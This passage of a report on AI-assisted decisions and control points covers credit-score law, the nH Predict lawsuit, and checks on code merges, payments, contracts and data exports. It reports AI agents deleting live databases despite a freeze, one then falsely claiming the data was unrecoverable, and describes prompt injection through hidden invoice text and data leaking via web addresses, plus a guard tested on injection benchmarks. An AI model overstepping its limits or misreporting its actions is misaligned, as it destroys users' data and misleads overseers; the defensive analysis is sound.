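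A score or recommendation can decide the outcome, even though most organisations would list only granting and refusing as approvals. This often happens through habit, as with the financial-crime analyst who always agrees with the agent.

A score threshold can decide an application without an officer. Suppose the lender gets 1,000 applications a month. Its software refuses the 200 with scores below 30, pays out on the 200 with scores above 80 and passes the other 600 to officers. The AI system only calculates the scores, but they decide the outcome for 400 applicants. A manager who raises the lower threshold from 30 to 35 might refuse another 40 people a month without seeing their names, so changing the threshold needs a control point too.

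Some organisations have people review only the refusals, which protects applicants from wrongful refusals but leaves every approval to the system. That may be a sensible way to save effort on small loans, but it works badly when there is a fixed amount to give out. If a council's system allocates 50 flats among 900 households and staff review only the rejections, a family can win its review after all the flats have been given away.

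### The credit score in the SCHUFA case

European law already treats some scores as decisions. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects people from decisions "based solely on automated processing, including profiling" that have legal effects for them or affect them "similarly significantly". Profiling means automatically using personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as reliability or economic situation.

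SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scores people on how likely they are to repay loans and passes the scores to lenders. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and she asked the agency for the data it held on her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It said it only supplied information and its partners made the decisions.

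The EU's Court of Justice rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It held that Article 22 applies when there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects. The court read "decision" broadly enough to include calculating a score, and everyone accepted that SCHUFA's scoring was profiling. On the effects, it relied on the German court's finding that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

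The court concluded that calculating a score is itself a decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it to make, carry out or end a contract. By this reasoning, the score still falls under Article 22 even if a bank employee later signs the refusal.

The court also had a practical reason for treating the score as a decision rather than as preparation for one. If only the bank's action counted as a decision, the agency wouldn't have to explain to the applicant how the score worked, and the bank couldn't explain it because it generally doesn't know.

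A decision covered by Article 22 is unlawful unless a contract makes it necessary, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. Even then, the organisation must provide safeguards, such as a way to contest the decision. Ruth Boardman, a privacy lawyer, points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that these duties fall on the credit agency as well as the lender.

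According to the legal commentary site Verfassungsblog (2023), the judgment treated the score as a decision because of a factual finding about how banks used it. The same score could therefore be a decision at one bank and only information at another, and the agency would have to find out which. The court didn't say what percentage of refusals would be enough for a score to count as a decision.

It is also less clear how the judgment applies to a bank that calculates its own scores. That bank can explain its scores, so the practical reason is weaker. If its officers examine each file carefully, it has a better argument than SCHUFA had that the decision isn't solely automated.

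### The AI Act's exception for preparatory work

The EU's AI Act classifies a system by its intended purpose. Annex III lists high-risk uses, including evaluating people's creditworthiness, filtering job applications and pricing health insurance. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making".

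To qualify, the system must do one of four things. It can perform "a narrow procedural task", such as sorting incoming documents by type. It can improve work that a person has finished, or detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing a person's assessment. Or it can perform "a preparatory task", such as translating a foreign payslip for a loan officer.

SCHUFA had described its work as close to preparation, but this exception wouldn't cover a credit score, because under Article 6(3) a listed system that profiles people is always high-risk. A lender that wants the exception for its summarising tool therefore has to keep judgements such as "living beyond her means" out of the summaries.

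The duties for these listed uses don't apply until 2 December 2027. The Act originally set a date of 2 August 2026, but an amending law that entered into force in July postponed it.

### Three American tests

In California, whether a recommendation counts as a decision depends on whether a person is really involved. The state's rules cover technology that processes personal information and replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's replies to public comments. The law firm Kegler Brown says technology substantially replaces human decision-making when a business uses its output to decide "without human involvement".

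California's rules on automated decisions cover significant decisions, which are those that provide or deny lending, housing, education, work or health care (Faegre Drinker, *CPPA Approves Regulations on Automated Decisionmaking Technology, Risk Assessments, Cybersecurity Audits*). People can opt out of automated decisions, although a business can offer them an appeal instead, according to the National Law Review. The state approved the rules in September 2025 (California Office of Administrative Law, *Notice of Approval of Regulatory Action*, 2025), and businesses must comply with those on automated decisions from 1 January 2027 (California Privacy Protection Agency, *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy*, 2025).

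The California Privacy Protection Agency had first proposed a much wider test. Its *CPPA Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* also covered technology that "substantially facilitate[s]" human decision-making, including a score that a person used as a key factor. Even a spreadsheet could count if a business used its formulas to decide which employees to dismiss. The agency narrowed the definition after public comments.

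Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, covers much of what California left out. It applies when the output of automated technology "materially influences" a consequential decision, such as one about lending, insurance or employment. The output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome, which it can do by scoring, ranking, recommending or "constraining". The law can still apply when a person makes the final decision. It excludes tools used solely to summarise, translate, draft or route information for human review, and narrow procedural tasks that produce no inference about the person.

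A Colorado lender covered by the law must tell applicants beforehand that it uses the technology. If it refuses an applicant, it must describe the decision and the technology's role in it within 30 days. The applicant can then ask for a person to reconsider, "to the extent commercially reasonable", and can have wrong data corrected, but not the score itself. Holland & Knight (2026), a law firm, notes that the law makes special accommodations for creditors, insurers and health organisations. For instance, a creditor can put the Colorado information in the refusal notice that federal law already requires.

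The governor signed this law on 14 May 2026. It replaced the state's 2024 AI Act, which will now never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The new duties begin on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays them (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency*, 2026).

The White House budget office, OMB, issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. Under it, an AI system is "high-impact" if its output is "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on, for example, someone's access to credit or insurance. The output doesn't have to be the only principal basis, and a system can be high-impact even with human oversight.

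Agencies must presume that AI is high-impact when it is used as a principal basis for granting federal loans or controlling health-insurance costs. An official who disagrees has to explain why in writing. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) still uses the same definition and requires agencies to report each high-impact use individually.

### Who counts as a human reviewer

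American lawmakers use many terms for a human check on an automated decision. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* found "review", "meaningful review", "involvement", "intervention" and others in state bills. A 2025 Virginia law, for example, requires some "human involvement" in critical criminal justice decisions. Other rules describe in more detail what the person must do, but the consequences of doing it differ from rule to rule.

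| Rule | What the reviewer needs | What a proper review changes |
|---|---|---|
| California | Knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and can change the decision | The automated-decision rules don't apply |
| Colorado | Has training and the power to override, considers the available primary evidence, understands the output's limits and main factors, and doesn't default to it | A refused applicant gets the reconsideration she asked for, but the law still applies |
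| GDPR, according to guidelines by European data protection authorities | Has the authority and competence to change the decision, and considers all the relevant data | The decision isn't solely automated |
| OMB | Provides oversight suited to the use | The system is still high-impact |

A signature alone would not meet any of the detailed standards. JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations* describes the California test as three requirements that must all be met. An officer who studies every file but has no authority to depart from the score therefore doesn't count as involved under that test, and neither does an officer with full authority who never opens the file.

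Colorado's requirement of primary evidence means that when a refused applicant asks for a review, the officer can't rely only on the AI system's summary of her payslips. Suppose the system misread her monthly pay as £1,200 rather than £2,100. The score and the summary would contain the same mistake and appear to confirm each other. The summary may still be ordinary assistance if the officer also has the payslips.

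### One loan workflow under five tests

Applying these rules to the same workflow shows how much the result depends on the test, though a single lender is unlikely to face all of them. The table assumes that the lender with 1,000 applications a month calculates its own scores and, for the last column, that it is a federal agency.

| What the system does | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act | California | Colorado | OMB |
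|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarises documents without judging the applicant | Not covered | Exempt, if it is a separate system | Not covered | Excluded | Probably not high-impact |
| Refuses applicants who score below 30 | Covered | High-risk | Covered | Covered | High-impact |
| Recommends an outcome to an officer who checks the payslips and sometimes disagrees | Probably not covered | High-risk | Not covered | Covered | Presumed high-impact, if a principal basis |
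| Recommends an outcome to an officer who accepts nearly all of them | Probably covered | High-risk | Covered | Covered | High-impact |
| Puts an application on hold for suspected fraud | Covered, if the effect is significant and nobody reviews it | Outside the credit category | Depends on the effect and on human review | Excluded | Presumed high-impact, if a principal basis |

The California column applies only if the state's privacy law covers the data. That law exempts information already subject to the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, and this exemption covers most of what people submit for personal loans. A bank may therefore have few duties to its loan applicants under the California rules, even when software rejects them.

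The tests differ most when the officer is careful. California exempts the system because she is really involved in the decision, while Colorado covers it because the recommendation still affects the result. Both positions make sense given what the rules do. California lets people opt out of decisions that no person makes, and applicants have less need for that when an officer reads their files. Colorado requires the lender to tell applicants that software influenced the result, which they may want to know however careful the officer was.

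The rules disagree in a different way about fraud holds. Colorado excludes fraud prevention and money-laundering controls from its definition of a consequential decision, and the AI Act leaves fraud detection out of its creditworthiness category. But OMB presumes that detecting attempted fraud against government services is a high-impact use. There are good reasons not to explain a fraud control to a fraudster, but an honest applicant whose loan stays on hold until the house sale falls through has lost as much as if the lender had refused her.

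An organisation should therefore use these tests to work out which notices, reviews and appeals it owes people, not to decide whether an action needs a check. The lender could have no legal duty in California for an action that binds it and changes somebody's life. By the four marks of a consequential action, the hold, the automatic refusals and the automatic grants each need their own control level, as does any recommendation that officers almost always accept.

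### Refusing health care

Health insurers often decide whether to pay for treatment before the patient gets it. Under California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, an insurer's software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues may decide what is medically necessary, and they must first consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

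The word "delay" covers cases that a ban on refusals would miss. Suppose an insurer's assistant is only allowed to sort requests, and it puts a request for a scan at the bottom of the queue because similar patients usually turned out not to need one. If the patient then waits five weeks, the assistant has delayed her care because of a prediction about medical need, even though it never refused the scan.

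A lawsuit against UnitedHealth, the largest American health insurer, alleges that staff were not free to reject a tool's predictions. UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth used the tool, called nH Predict, to estimate how long patients would need care after leaving hospital, for example in a nursing home. The estates of two patients sued in a federal court in Minnesota in November 2023.

The complaint alleges that UnitedHealth used the tool in place of doctors' judgement and stopped paying for care too early. It alleges that managers set a target of keeping nursing-home stays within 1% of the predicted length and disciplined employees who departed from the predictions. It also alleges that more than 90% of the refusals patients appealed were reversed, although only about 0.2% of patients appealed. UnitedHealth denies that the tool makes coverage decisions and describes it as a guide to the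 care a patient may need.

The court hasn't found any of these allegations to be true. In February 2025, it dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law displaced them, but let the claims for breach of contract and of good faith go ahead. The insurer had told patients in its plan documents that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions, so the court could compare the insurer's conduct with its promises. California's SB 1120 probably wouldn't have helped these patients, because they had Medicare Advantage plans, which federal law largely shields from state rules.

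Even if the 90% figure is correct, it covers only refusals that people appealed, so it isn't the tool's error rate. If people appealed 0.2% of 100,000 refusals, 180 of the 200 appeals would succeed. Nobody would have re-examined the other 99,800 refusals, and people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

The alleged target would be better evidence that the prediction worked as the decision. For a predicted stay of 20 days, 1% is less than five hours, so staff couldn't have given a patient even one extra day and still met the target. If the target applied to the average stay instead, they could have given one patient more time only by giving others less.

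### Approvals that nobody announces

The insurer tells the patient that it has stopped paying, but other decisions produce no message, and the people affected may never learn of them. OMB's description of risk covers cases where an AI application "silently declines to take an action".

Closing an alert is one such decision, because it means the payment won't be investigated. Banks' software raises an alert when a payment looks suspicious, and an AI system may score the alerts and close those below a threshold. If an alert concerned an old man sending his savings to a fraudster, closing it lets his next payment go through too. A wrongly refused borrower may complain, but this customer doesn't know that an alert existed. The bank can't rely on complaints to find such mistakes, so it needs someone to investigate a random sample of the closed alerts.

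Ranking can also reject people without a human decision, as the admissions assistant's scores did to applicants whose statements the panel never opened. Suppose a recruiter reads only the top 40 of 400 job applicants ranked by an AI system. The recruiter may study those 40 carefully enough to meet California's standard for human involvement, but for the other 360 the ranking has replaced a human decision. The employer can't cite the careful review of the shortlist as evidence that a person rejected the rest. The case is clearer still in Colorado, where the law lists ranking as one way to influence a decision.

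A missed deadline can grant or refuse a request, depending on the rule. An employer may treat a leave request as approved if nobody answers within five days, while a manufacturer may close a warranty claim if nobody has assessed it within 30 days. An assistant that decides which requests staff see first can therefore settle the outcome by leaving a request at the bottom of the list.

An inventory of tool calls won't include these omissions, because the assistant makes no call. The organisation has to start from its own rules and list every case where silence or the passage of time has a result. It can then use ordinary software that doesn't depend on the assistant's ranking to warn a named person before each deadline. Not every failure to act belongs on this list. An assistant that doesn't suggest a cheaper loan has made no decision about the applicant, unless the lender has promised to offer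 her the cheapest one.

### Telling reliance from influence

If a recommendation counts as a decision because it influences one, almost all ordinary assistance may count as a decision too. A summary that mentions a missed payment in its first line influences a loan officer, and so do the documents a search tool finds. If an organisation put a control point on all of these, people would click through them reflexively, which would make the control points useless.

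California's businesses made a legal version of this argument. CalChamber (2025), the state's chamber of commerce, wanted the opt-out right limited to significant decisions made without human involvement. Another comment published by the California Privacy Protection Agency objected that the draft rules would regulate human decisions when the agency had the power to regulate only automated ones.

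Mondaq's *AI Discrimination*, an article about American employment law, argues that the employer always makes the decision. On this view, a manager who relies on software is still deciding, and if nobody oversees the software, the employer has chosen that arrangement and is liable for the result. This is a good account of who should answer for a wrongful rejection, but it doesn't help anyone decide where to put a check, because an employer can be liable for a rejection that no person considered.

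The objection is right that influence is too low a standard. A better test is whether the outcome follows the advice even when there is good evidence against it. The missed payment in the summary's first line will influence an officer, but she can disregard it if she opens the bank statement and sees that the bank was at fault. The summary is still only assisting her, because she has another source and uses it.

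An organisation can start by checking what information the decision-maker has besides the AI's recommendation. A loan officer who sees only the score, or a score and a summary from the same system, has no independent grounds for disagreeing, so her agreement adds no check, even if she thinks hard about every case.

The lender can next count how often officers depart from the recommendations, but the number is easy to misread. If officers agree with 98% of recommendations, they may be following them blindly, or the recommendations may be good. The lender can learn more from cases where the file contains something the system didn't take into account. Suppose 40 applicants in a month enclose a contract for a new, better-paid job, and the system recommends refusing them because of their old salary. If officers grant 25 of these loans, they are reading the files, but if they grant only one, the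 system's recommendations are working as decisions.

The consequences for an officer who disagrees also matter. If following the advice takes one click, while departing from it requires a written justification and counts against a monthly target, a low rate of departures may reflect only these incentives rather than agreement with the advice. This is why the alleged 1% target matters so much in the nH Predict case.

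The organisation should count overturned grants and overturned refusals separately, because the overall rate can look like real review even when officers accept every recommended refusal. Suppose a lender's system recommends granting 900 loans and refusing 100, and officers overturn 50 of the grants but none of the refusals. They have overturned 5% of the recommendations, but every applicant the system recommended refusing was refused. Unless the officers can show that they examined those files and had other evidence for agreeing, the lender should treat a recommendation to refuse as a refusal.

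## Committing code, records, money and contracts

After a lender grants a loan, somebody still has to record it, pay out the money and agree the terms with the borrower. People call all of these steps "committing". Programmers also use the word for a much smaller step, saving a version of some files in Git. That version is often only on the programmer's own laptop, so she can fix any mistakes before anyone else sees them.

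Committing a change to a database makes it permanent and visible to everyone who uses the database. Suppose a hotel's AI assistant updates the prices of 200 rooms and enters £19 for one of them instead of £190. The booking site shows the old price until the assistant commits the update, after which a guest can immediately book the room for £19.

A company commits money when it releases it to someone else, and makes a binding promise when it gives its word to someone who can hold the company to it. An assistant can make such a promise without using a button or form. For example, emailing "Yes, that works" may be enough to order 400 chairs.

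A rule that every action called a "commit" needs sign-off would interrupt a programmer dozens of times a day and miss an order for chairs. It works better to put the control point just before other people may begin to rely on the result.

### When other people can rely on the result

The table shows how a company might treat each step if its assistant writes code, keeps accounts and prepares payments.

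| Step | Who can rely on it | Control level |
|---|---|---|
| Edit code in a private copy | Nobody else | Proceed and log |
| Commit the edit locally | Nobody else | Proceed and log |
| Open a pull request in a private repository | Reviewers, who know it is a proposal | Proceed and log |
| Merge it into the shared code | Colleagues, who build on it | Sign-off first |
| Deploy it | Customers | Sign-off first |
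| Prepare an accounting entry | The accountant who checks it | Proceed and log |
| Post the entry to the ledger | Anyone who uses the accounts | Proceed and notify, with sign-off above a set amount |
| Close the month | Managers, lenders and the tax authority | Not delegated to AI |
| Enter a payment instruction | The person who releases it | Proceed and log |
| Release the payment | The bank, and soon the payee | Sign-off first |
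| Settle the payment | The payee, who now has the money | Too late for a check |

A local commit can still cause trouble later. Git keeps earlier versions, so if an agent commits a file containing a password and removes the password in the next commit, it stays in the history. Colleagues will receive it when somebody uploads the work.

Reversing a merge removes the code but doesn't repair whatever colleagues have built on it since. In some teams a merge also starts deployment automatically, so it needs the stricter of the controls for merging and deployment. After deployment, going back to the old version stops a fault without undoing its effects. If the new version charged 3,000 customers twice, somebody still has to refund them.

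*Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes that a person approve each merge of AI-written code that handles logins, encryption or access rights. It would let an agent deploy its own patch without individual approval if the patch has passed a fixed set of tests, goes to a small group of users first, and can be rolled back automatically. Deployment can have the looser control, even though it comes after merging, because a quick and reliable rollback limits the damage. But rollback only helps if somebody notices the fault quickly. The first few users will notice if a patch crashes the app, but a patch that slightly miscalculates their tax may reach everybody before anyone notices.

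Suppose an assistant records a £60,000 roof repair in a company's accounts as a new asset instead of an expense. While the entry waits for an accountant, it is only a suggestion. Posting it adds nearly £60,000 to the company's reported profit, and a director might approve bonuses based on that figure. Accountants usually correct a posted entry by posting its opposite, which fixes the total but doesn't reverse any bonuses already approved. Once the month has closed, the figure may also be in a report to the company's bank, so somebody has to reopen the month or explain a correction in a later one.

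Some people may rely on an entry even earlier, for instance if the company's cash forecast includes unposted entries.

A payment instruction names the payee, the account and the amount. Releasing it tells the bank to pay, and the transfer becomes final at settlement, which can follow within seconds if the transfer is instant. A supplier may act even before settlement, for example by loading the lorry as soon as an automatic "payment sent" notice arrives. Release is therefore the last step the company can be sure of controlling, so the person who releases a payment needs to see the final account number as well as the amount.

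### One party prepares, another releases

Companies have long had one employee prepare a payment and another release it, a practice accountants call separation of duties. A dishonest clerk then needs an accomplice, and the second employee can catch the first one's mistakes.

A company that replaces both employees with AI systems keeps the two steps but may lose the protection. Suppose one assistant prepares supplier payments and another checks them, and a forged invoice contains hidden text telling AI systems to treat its new bank details as verified. Both assistants read the invoice, so the same trick may work on both.

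They may share ordinary blind spots too. According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, the engineering standard IEEE 1012 treats a checker as independent if it is technically, managerially and financially separate from the developer. Two firms can meet all three conditions and still use the same model, or different models trained on much the same text. The paper therefore proposes measuring independence for each pair of systems:

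*ρ* = share of the preparer's own errors that the checker misses ÷ share of independently planted errors that it misses

A ratio of 1 means the two systems fail independently, and a higher ratio means they tend to fail together. Suppose the preparer gets 100 payments wrong. The checker misses 10% of the errors that accountants plant as a test but 40% of the preparer's own, so *ρ* is 4. From the test, the company would expect 10 wrong payments to get through, but 40 do. The company would need to repeat the measurement whenever either model changes.

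The evidence that AI systems share blind spots comes from code rather than payments. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment in which Ron, Baudry and Monperrus had five coding agents, using 23 models between them, write 48 versions of the same program. Many versions failed in the same places, especially where the specification was hard or ambiguous. Even so, a majority vote among three versions cut average failures from about 387 to 131. Nogueira and colleagues found that combining five versions gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the versions had failed independently. Both studies are preprints. They suggest that a second AI system is worth having, but that a company shouldn't treat it as equivalent to a second person.

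Ordinary software with fixed rules is a more independent checker. It can compare an invoice with the order and the delivery note, and the bank account with the one on file. Hidden text in the invoice won't affect the comparison. But the software checks only what somebody wrote a rule for. It would pass an invoice for 400 chairs that the company ordered and received, even if the office has room for only 40.

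Separation of duties can also fail because of the accounts an assistant uses. Suppose an assistant helps both a clerk and her manager, and can log in as either. It enters a payment under the clerk's name and releases it under the manager's. The payment software records that two people handled the payment, although the assistant did both steps and neither person checked them.

Code review has a similar gap. An engineer asks an agent to write a change, the agent opens the pull request under its own name, and the engineer approves it. This satisfies a rule that nobody may approve their own code, but only one person has been involved. To keep preparation and approval separate, the company should give the agent its own account, with permission to prepare work but not release it, and treat whoever assigned the task as the preparer, so that somebody else has to approve the work.

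### Contracts made by software

The assistant answered the chair supplier without a separate release step. American law largely prevents the company from arguing that it can't have agreed to anything because nobody there read the message.

Every state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA), a model law. Under Minnesota's version (Minnesota Statutes, *Automated Transactions*), the parties' "electronic agents" can form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed the electronic agents' actions". An electronic agent can also form a contract with a person. Under the federal E-SIGN Act, a contract in interstate or foreign commerce can't lose its legal effect solely because an electronic agent helped to make it, so long as the agent's action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound".

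The E-SIGN Act of 2000, codified in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, defines an electronic agent as a program or other automated means used to start an action or respond to records without a person's review at the time. The law firm Proskauer writes in *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI* that AI agents arguably fit this definition.

These laws remove one defence, but they don't make every message a contract. A court would still use ordinary contract law to decide whether the parties had agreed and on what terms. To decide who is bound, it could start with the notes that accompany UETA. According to Proskauer, under these notes the user of a machine is responsible for what the machine does, and the necessary intention comes from "the programming and use of the machine".

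That explanation works well for a website that sells books at listed prices, but it is harder to apply to an AI agent because one company usually builds the agent and another uses it, and the two may want different things. For example, a developer could design a shopping agent to favour a partner's store even when another store is cheaper. If the agent then buys the more expensive product, its "programming" and its "use" reflect different intentions.

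Proskauer also describes mistakes that the old rules don't clearly settle. A user asks for two boxes of "101 Dalmatians" dog food, and the agent orders 101 two-packs. Another asks for running shoes under $100, and the agent buys a pair for £250. In both cases, the seller may have a valid contract with the user, who may try to recover the money from the agent's developer. Developers' terms of service often disclaim responsibility, but a court might refuse to enforce them.

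UETA's remedies for errors depend on the circumstances, including whether the parties had agreed on a procedure for catching mistakes and whether a person was dealing with a machine. New York's electronic signature law doesn't expressly mention electronic agents, so courts there might turn to E-SIGN. All of this comes from a law firm's analysis, not a ruling, and a company would be unwise to count on any of it to cancel a purchase.

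A company can protect itself better before a purchase than after it. An agent told to spend less than $100 may still spend more, but a payment card with a $100 limit will block the larger charge. The company can also tell its regular suppliers that only a numbered purchase order binds it, and give the agent no way to issue one. A supplier would then find it harder to justify relying on an email from the agent. The company's case would be weaker if it had spent the past six months paying for orders the agent had accepted by email.

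### Two deleted databases

In July 2025, an AI agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of an app that Jason Lemkin, the founder of the software business community SaaStr, was using it to build. According to SaaStr's *Replit's New Release Address Most of the Challenges We Hit Vibe Coding*, the database held records on 1,206 executives and more than 1,196 companies.

Fortune's *AI coding tool Replit wiped database, called it a catastrophic failure* (2025) reports that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze", which should have prevented any changes to the live system. SaaStr says the agent had received eleven warnings in capital letters. But the freeze was only an instruction to the model. Nothing in the software enforced it, and the agent still had direct access to the live database.

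SaaStr had also assumed that the app's test and live versions used separate databases, but they shared one. Anyone who classified the agent's work as "development" would have thought it safe. A list of destinations would have shown that real users depended on the same tables. SaaStr could then have given "Delete a table in the live database" its own entry, marked it "not delegated to AI", and given the agent a login that worked only on a separate copy.

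After the deletion, the agent produced a false statement that it had destroyed every version of the database. SaaStr recovered its data but says the statement nearly prevented the recovery. The Stack's *Vibe coding CEO deletes production database* (2025) found that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. People should not rely on an agent's output to determine whether its mistake can be undone.

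Replit's agent can no longer change the live database, according to Replit's *Development and production*. It works on a development copy, and changes to that copy's structure reach the live database when the user publishes the app and approves them, so publishing is now the control point. If someone renames a column during development and doesn't confirm the new name when publishing, Replit deletes the live data in that column. A user who approves the changes without checking them can therefore still lose data that the agent couldn't have deleted directly.

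The agent that deleted PocketOS's database in April 2026 was also doing what looked like safe work. Crane writes that it was on a routine task in a test environment when it hit a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume. When he asked why, the agent replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the test environment. A model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but people also misjudge what a test environment shares with a live one, as SaaStr did.

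The agent quoted a safety rule against destructive or irreversible Git commands. Crane treats the deletion as a breach of that rule, but the rule's wording doesn't cover it, because the agent sent its request to a hosting company, not to Git. A ban on deleting stored data by any route would have included the deletion, but Crane rightly argues that the token system and the programming interface should enforce such limits.

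Crane and Railway disagree about whether a safer token was available. Crane says nobody could limit a Railway token by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says Railway offered tokens limited to a single project or environment, but admits that the setup process didn't make the choice obvious and led to a token with access to the whole account. A token limited to the test environment would have protected the live data. A token limited to PocketOS's live project might not have, because the limits, as Abdelwahab describes them, restrict where a token works, not what it can do there. The safest classification would have marked "delete a storage volume" as not delegated to AI, and Railway's interface would have refused the agent's request whichever token it found.

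In ABC News' *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026), both Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, say that Railway restored the data within 30 minutes of the two men making contact. But Crane had posted a public message to Cooper within ten minutes of the deletion, and more than 30 hours later he still didn't know whether the data could be recovered.

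### Holding an action back

Staging puts time between a request and its full effect. A company can hold a payment for two hours before releasing it, or let a customer cancel an order until the warehouse packs it. A soft delete hides data but keeps it for a set period. These delays can lower an action's class, as Railway's 48-hour window now does for deletions. A company might then let an agent act and notify someone instead of asking for sign-off.

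Railway also offers what Abdelwahab calls staged changes. The software collects proposed changes, shows how they differ from the current setup and applies none until somebody deploys them. A reviewer can reject one change and keep the rest. Staging didn't stop the PocketOS deletion, because the agent used an older route that bypassed staging. A hold has to cover every route to the action, and the agent must not be able to lift it.

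A soft delete may preserve the data but still disrupt service for the people who use it. When somebody removes a live database on Replit, the app loses access immediately. Replit keeps the data for seven days, but the owner has to ask its support staff to restore it. If the app is a shop, customers can't place orders in the meantime, even if the data is later recovered intact.

Holding payments from 11 p.m. to 1 a.m. only delays mistakes if nobody is checking payments at that hour. The company should also hold back any "payment scheduled" notice along with the payment. For a contract, a cancellation window helps only if the other side has agreed to it. If the company accepts the chair supplier's offer on Monday, it can't claim on Tuesday that it had 48 hours to cancel.

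The longer an approved action waits, the more chance there is for someone or something to change it. *Breaking the Apple-Siri EU DMA Deadlock Without Sacrificing Privacy or Security* (Das, 2026) proposes a second check called "execution finality". An AI assistant's request would have no effect until protected parts of the system had validated it. Just before the action took effect, the system would compare it with what had been authorised and refuse it if anything differed. In the paper's example, a user authorises an assistant to send one tax return to one address within 30 seconds, and the system would refuse a different file, a different address or a late attempt.

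Das, who describes himself as an independent inventor, published his proposal for phone assistants as an individual Internet-Draft. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, does not endorse these working documents. The check would suit a supplier payment, because the software could compare the account number at release with the one the manager approved. It wouldn't help if the manager had approved the wrong account, and it would be hard to apply to a contract negotiated over six emails, because nobody can say beforehand which email will complete the agreement.

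## Exporting data and triggering further work

Das's check compares the file and the address with what the user authorised, so it works only if the software detects that data is about to leave. Command names do not reliably show this. In a hospital's records system, a button labelled "Export" might save a list to a doctor's own folder, while a command named "open page" might send a diagnosis to a stranger's server.

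It is safer to treat an action as an export if someone who couldn't read the data before can read it afterwards. "Someone" includes a company whose computers receive the data, even if none of its employees looks at it.

### Who can read it afterwards

A ward manager asks the hospital's AI assistant for a spreadsheet of her 28 patients. The assistant clicks "Export" and saves the file in a folder that only she can open. She could already see all 28 records, so this doesn't count as an export, and the assistant can proceed and log it. But if the folder synchronises with her personal cloud account, the same click does count as an export, because the company that runs the account receives the file. When she moves to another job, she will also lose access to those patients' records but still have the spreadsheet, unless the hospital deletes it.

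Now the assistant copies the spreadsheet to the research team's folder. The file stays on the hospital's computers, but 25 researchers who had no access to these patients' records can now read their names and test results. Copying the file is therefore an export, and it needs sign-off unless somebody has already approved the team's access to those records.

A query to an outside service is an export if it reveals something about a patient. If the assistant asks a drug database whether warfarin interacts with a certain antibiotic, it sends two drug names and reveals nothing about any patient, but adding "for Anna Berg, aged 62" makes the query an export. Leaving out the name isn't always enough, because a question about a 14-year-old with a disease that only three people in the country have could still identify her. The hospital can avoid judging each query by giving the assistant a form that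 accepts only drug names.

Web addresses can carry data too. When software opens a page, it sends the site the page's address, including any search terms in it, and many sites log these requests. If the assistant puts a patient's name and test result in the address, the site's owner can read both, even if the page doesn't exist. The assistant might do this innocently, because many search forms work this way or because a page it read earlier contained an instruction to do so.

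The definition, strictly applied, also covers most uses of the assistant itself. If another company runs the model on its own servers, that company receives every record the assistant reads. Stopping the assistant before it reads each record would make it useless, so the hospital should decide once, in its contract, which records the company may receive. If the contract covers appointment letters but not psychiatric notes, giving the assistant a psychiatric note is an unauthorised export.

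The hospital has to follow the GDPR's transfer rules and US export controls where they apply, but neither would prompt it to check the copy in the research team's folder. The transfer rules apply when personal data goes to an organisation in a country outside the European Economic Area, and letting someone there view the data remotely can be enough. They don't apply to the researchers' copy, although other parts of the GDPR do. US export controls cover certain goods, software and technical knowledge, and showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as an export to that person's country. These controls would rarely affect patient records, but might affect a hospital laboratory's work on dangerous germs.

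### When reading a web page discloses something

Many permission schemes let an agent read freely and stop it only when it tries to write. They count a web visit as reading, whatever the address contains. Even the draft catalogue in *Can You Undo It?* lists a tool for fetching web pages under "no effect". Waghmare and Sufi's software therefore adds a guard that records whether the agent has read any data in the current session. If it has, the guard treats every call that could send data out as irreversible and requires a person's approval, unless all the destinations are on an approved list.

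The researchers tested the guard on 2,158 recorded runs of one model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The recordings came from AgentDojo, which tests whether planted instructions can mislead an agent, and tau-squared-bench, which tests agents in conversation. There was no attack in 1,209 of the runs. In the other 949, the material the agent worked with contained planted instructions. The researchers went through the recorded calls and counted where each rule would have made the guard stop and ask, without running the model again.

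| Rule | Harmful actions stopped, out of 29 | Stops in the 1,209 harmless runs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop only high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 |
| Stop writes but not reads | 18 | 1,895 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 |
| Treat web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 |
| Treat every web visit as irreversible | 29 | 1,911 |

The guard stopped 11 more harmful actions than the read/write rule, with only nine more stops in the harmless runs. It caught all 11 because it treated a web visit as a possible disclosure. When the researchers treated web visits as ordinary reads, the guard stopped 18 harmful actions, the same number as the read/write rule.

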